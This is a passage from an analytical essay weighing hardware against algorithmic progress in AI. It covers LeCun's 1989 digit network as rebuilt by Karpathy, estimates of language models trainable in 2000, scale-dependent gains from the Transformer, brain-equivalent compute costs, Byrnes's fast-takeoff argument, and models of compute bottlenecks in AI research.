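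| Version | Wrong answers on new digits |
|---|---|
| As LeCun and colleagues reported in 1989 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 4.09% |
| Original methods, 50,000 training images | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, original number of images | 1.59% |
| Modern methods, 50,000 training images | 1.25% |

Modern methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors, while roughly seven times as much data removed a third. The first new method, a different measure of error during training, let the network fit its training images perfectly but made it slightly worse on new ones. A better rule for adjusting the parameters then reduced the error to 3.59 per cent. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, to give the network more varied examples, reduced it to 2.19 per cent. The last gain came mostly from dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that it doesn't rely too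 much on any one part.

These improvements did not need a faster computer than LeCun had. The improved network would have taken almost 12 days to train on the 1989 workstation, and once trained, it would have run as fast as the original. Better programming therefore helped a great deal on this problem without better hardware. But Karpathy soon ran out of improvements and concluded that going much further would take a larger network, and so a bigger computer. Several well-known inventions made since 1989 did not help him, because they mainly make very large networks easier to train.

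Karpathy also knew which changes to try. Someone in 1989 would have had to find them by experiment, with each attempt taking three to twelve days. Karpathy's laptop could have repeated the original three-day training run 2,880 times in the same three days. Some of his knowledge probably existed only because later researchers could run so many experiments. In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), LeCun says that the available hardware and software tools greatly influenced the progress of neural networks.

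### A language model in the year 2000

A similar exercise shows how far the machines of 2000 could have gone with today's methods. By Moravec's account, the best supercomputers at the end of the 1990s did about 10^12 calculations a second and could have 10^12 bytes of memory. If one of them had spent a year training a language model at 40 per cent of full speed, it would have done

0.4 × 10^12 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

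At 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 120N^2 FLOP, so the best size would have been

N = √(1.3 × 10^19 ÷ 120) ≈ 330 million parameters,

trained on 6.6 billion tokens. The model would have fitted easily in memory, and the web, which had over a billion pages by then, could have supplied the text. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and got over 10^13 operations a second, which by the same calculation would be enough for about a billion parameters. So a university could have trained something like GPT-2 about fifteen years early, had anyone known how.

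That is strong evidence for McCarthy's side, although 40 per cent is probably generous. In his replies to Hanson, Moravec describes using a parallel computer with 4,096 processors in 1992. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk. Most of the fastest machines also belonged to laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or broke codes, and those laboratories would hardly have given up a year of computing for an untested idea.

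GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs but was not much use for work. GPT-3 was more useful, but training it on the machine of 2000 would have taken about 25,000 years. Later methods could shorten that a great deal, but even a thousandfold reduction would leave 25 years. Programming held back the first demonstrations of language models, but even with better programming, hardware would have held back the models that people wanted to pay for.

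### Methods that pay off only on large machines

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation on a small machine as on a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption is badly wrong for the most important improvements. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace the gain to particular inventions.

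The study measured each improvement by dividing the computation the old method needed by the computation the new one needed to reach the same performance. This gain may change with the amount of computation used. Small networks were trained with and without the main inventions of the period. Most inventions gave less than a twofold gain, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the combined inventions achieved only 7.9-fold. Including gains reported by other researchers still left the total below 100-fold for small training runs.

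Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and is now used in nearly all language models. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern Transformer. At a better level it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating the trend to the scale of leading training runs in 2017 gives 77 times. Transformers with and without the inventions made since 2017 improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so those inventions reduce the computation needed by roughly the same factor at every size.

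A second gain that depends on scale came from correcting a rule for dividing computation between more parameters and more data. The earlier rule worked well for small networks but became less accurate as networks grew. Together, the known improvements give a 3,360-fold gain when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, and the two that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues trained no network larger than 29 million parameters. The limit of 100-fold for small runs has much better support. Spread over eleven years, it is a gain of at most 1.5 times a year, compared with 2.5 times for the full 22,000-fold gain.

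This makes it hard to divide the credit between programming and hardware. Most of the 22,000-fold gain required both, since an LSTM trained on the same chips would have done much worse, and the better method would have saved far less on the machines of 2012. Training budgets grew about fourfold a year over this period, so the apparently steady stream of new ideas may largely be a few ideas used on ever larger machines.

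Large machines also make it easier to recognise a good idea. A typical AI researcher's 500-MIPS computer of 1998, running for a year, would have done about 1.6 × 10^16 operations. That is at the very bottom of the range over which Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves, where the Transformer's advantage is smallest. A researcher who had thought of the Transformer then might have seen a modest improvement after a year's work and moved on to something else. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the advantage is 20 to 50 times for runs of around 10^19 FLOP, so it would have been obvious on a supercomputer.

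McCarthy could still object that all of this concerns methods that rely on large amounts of computation, and that a method based on a real understanding of intelligence might work on a small machine from the start. The history of neural networks does not rule this out, but researchers have not found such a method in seventy years of looking.

### Hardware that matches a brain at a brain's price

If computing power were the only obstacle, human-level AI should arrive once enough computing power is affordable. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gave a 30 per cent chance that enough was already affordable, a 45 per cent chance that it would become so by 2040 and a 25 per cent chance that it would become so later. It counted hardware as human-level if it computed as much as a brain and cost no more to run than a person's wage, very roughly $100 an hour. At that rate, a computer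 that lasts three years could cost up to $2.6 million.

The time left is

years = log(H ÷ C) ÷ log(R),

where H is the performance per dollar that would match a person, C is the current performance per dollar, and R is the factor by which it grows each year. AI Impacts took the brain's computation from the communication method, which gave 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. With the extreme values for each quantity, the answer ranged from 14 years before 2017 to 41 years after it.

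As a rough update, an Nvidia H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, so $100 an hour rents forty of them, which together provide about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is within AI Impacts' range for the brain. By Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, one H100 is enough to match the brain, and $100 an hour has been able to rent that much computation for some years.

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, described what people might expect when hardware reaches human level. If the brain uses simple methods, a group that collects enough hardware and tries fairly hard would get human-level AI almost at once. If the brain depends on secrets that no realistic amount of hardware could replace, nothing special would happen. She thought the truth was probably somewhere in between, which would make the arrival of human-level hardware an unusually likely time for human-level AI. If that time passed uneventfully, people could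 conclude that hardware was not overwhelmingly important.

Language models became useful for a wide range of skilled work in the early 2020s, just as renting a brain's worth of computation became cheaper than hiring a person. In 1998 Moravec had forecast that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s, so his dates look much better now than they did when most researchers expected to wait for centuries. However, falling prices probably mattered because they let companies train models on hundreds of times the computation in a human upbringing, not because they made a mind cheap to run. The models' abilities depended on that training computation. Moravec had also expected robots to lead the way and language to follow, roughly as in evolution, but so far language has come first.

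### Thirty person-years

Byrnes believes that hardware stopped being the obstacle some time ago. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models are the wrong kind of program and will never found and run a large company without help. He expects someone to find a different method, similar to how the human cortex learns, that would need about one gaming graphics card even for training. He guesses that once this method does anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He defines superintelligent as much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He contrasts his estimate with the scenario *AI 2027*, which allows millions of person-years for the same step.

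He does not claim the method will be easy to find. He thinks most of the work is getting it to do anything language models can't, and that almost nobody will pay attention to it until then. He therefore expects the change to look sudden, with the method going from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years or less.

His main evidence is that a single human brain design, described by a fairly small genome, was enough for farming, physics and computers without being redesigned for each subject. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful early but then, in his view, don't easily go beyond what people know. He compares the new method with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a good human player was hard, but making it much better than any person then took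 very little extra work. Designers could also make the artificial brain larger or faster, or copy it.

Byrnes's explanation for why nobody has found such a valuable method is that simple ideas sometimes take a long time to find. For example, people put wheels on suitcases surprisingly late. He also argues that anything slowing the last stage would have to let the method do impressive work but keep it from reaching superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of anything that would do both.

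AlphaZero had an exact simulator of its games and a clear result at the end of each one. A machine that has to learn chemistry or management has neither, so it may need experience that comes no faster than laboratories and other people can provide. Byrnes expects training from birth to adulthood to take perhaps a couple of weeks, because the designers can run many parts at once, but that works only for experience that a computer can generate or that already exists in recordings and text.

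Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support Byrnes. If two changes account for most of a decade's progress, a long series of small improvements matters less than people often suppose, and one more large change could matter just as much. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that to the extent language models do benefit from many small improvements, it is because they depend on data and computation in a way his method would not. But Gundlach and colleagues' results also show that small experiments can be a poor guide to which method will work best on large machines.

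### Computation as an input to research

In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec tried to work out the trade-off between researchers and computers in AI research. He imagined 1,000 researchers who each cost $100,000 a year and each use a computer costing the same. He assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every year and that the computers become powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. If the funders dismiss half the researchers and give the rest computers twice as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 19. If they keep only ten people and give each a $10 million supercomputer, it is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because progress depends on luck, which depends on how many people are trying.

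Hanson replied that the model lacked what economists call a production function, a formula for the rate of discovery given the number of researchers and the power of their machines. He noted that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

Whitfill and Wu made a first attempt to measure such a function in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which describes how well thinking can replace computation in AI research. A standard formula, with both inputs equally important, is

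progress = (½L^r + ½K^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ,

L is the amount of thinking and K is the amount of computation, both relative to today. Suppose AI systems increase the thinking a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. If σ is 2, research goes 266 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, it goes twice as fast. As σ approaches 0, the extra thinking makes no difference because the number of chips limits research.

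Whitfill and Wu reach nearly opposite estimates with two models. In their basic model, thinking is a good substitute for computation. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading systems, σ is about 0, meaning that thinking can barely substitute for computation at all. They had too little data to decide between the two, particularly on wages and on how much computing companies used for research. But the study does show that the answer depends heavily on whether researchers have to test their ideas at full scale. They will often have to if many good methods, like the Transformer, show their value only on large machines.

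More recent work describes the problem but doesn't measure it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, models AI systems that help improve the next generation of AI systems. Shortages of human labour, of data, or of computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers could each weaken this loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so that doubling their effort less than doubles progress. But it leaves out the computation needed for experiments, so it can't be used to predict when a shortage of computation would stop the process.

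All of these models describe research on systems that take a vast amount of computation to train. Byrnes expects one that doesn't, and his estimate of 30 person-years depends on that expectation being right. If each researcher wants one full-scale training run a week, 30 person-years of work means about 1,500 runs. At his lowest estimate for running a mind, 10^11 FLOP/s, twenty years of learning takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which one gaming card can do in nine days. All 1,500 runs would use about a third of the computation that went into GPT-3, and a small company could afford that much. At his cautious upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, the 1,500 runs would use nearly five times the computation that went into GPT-4.
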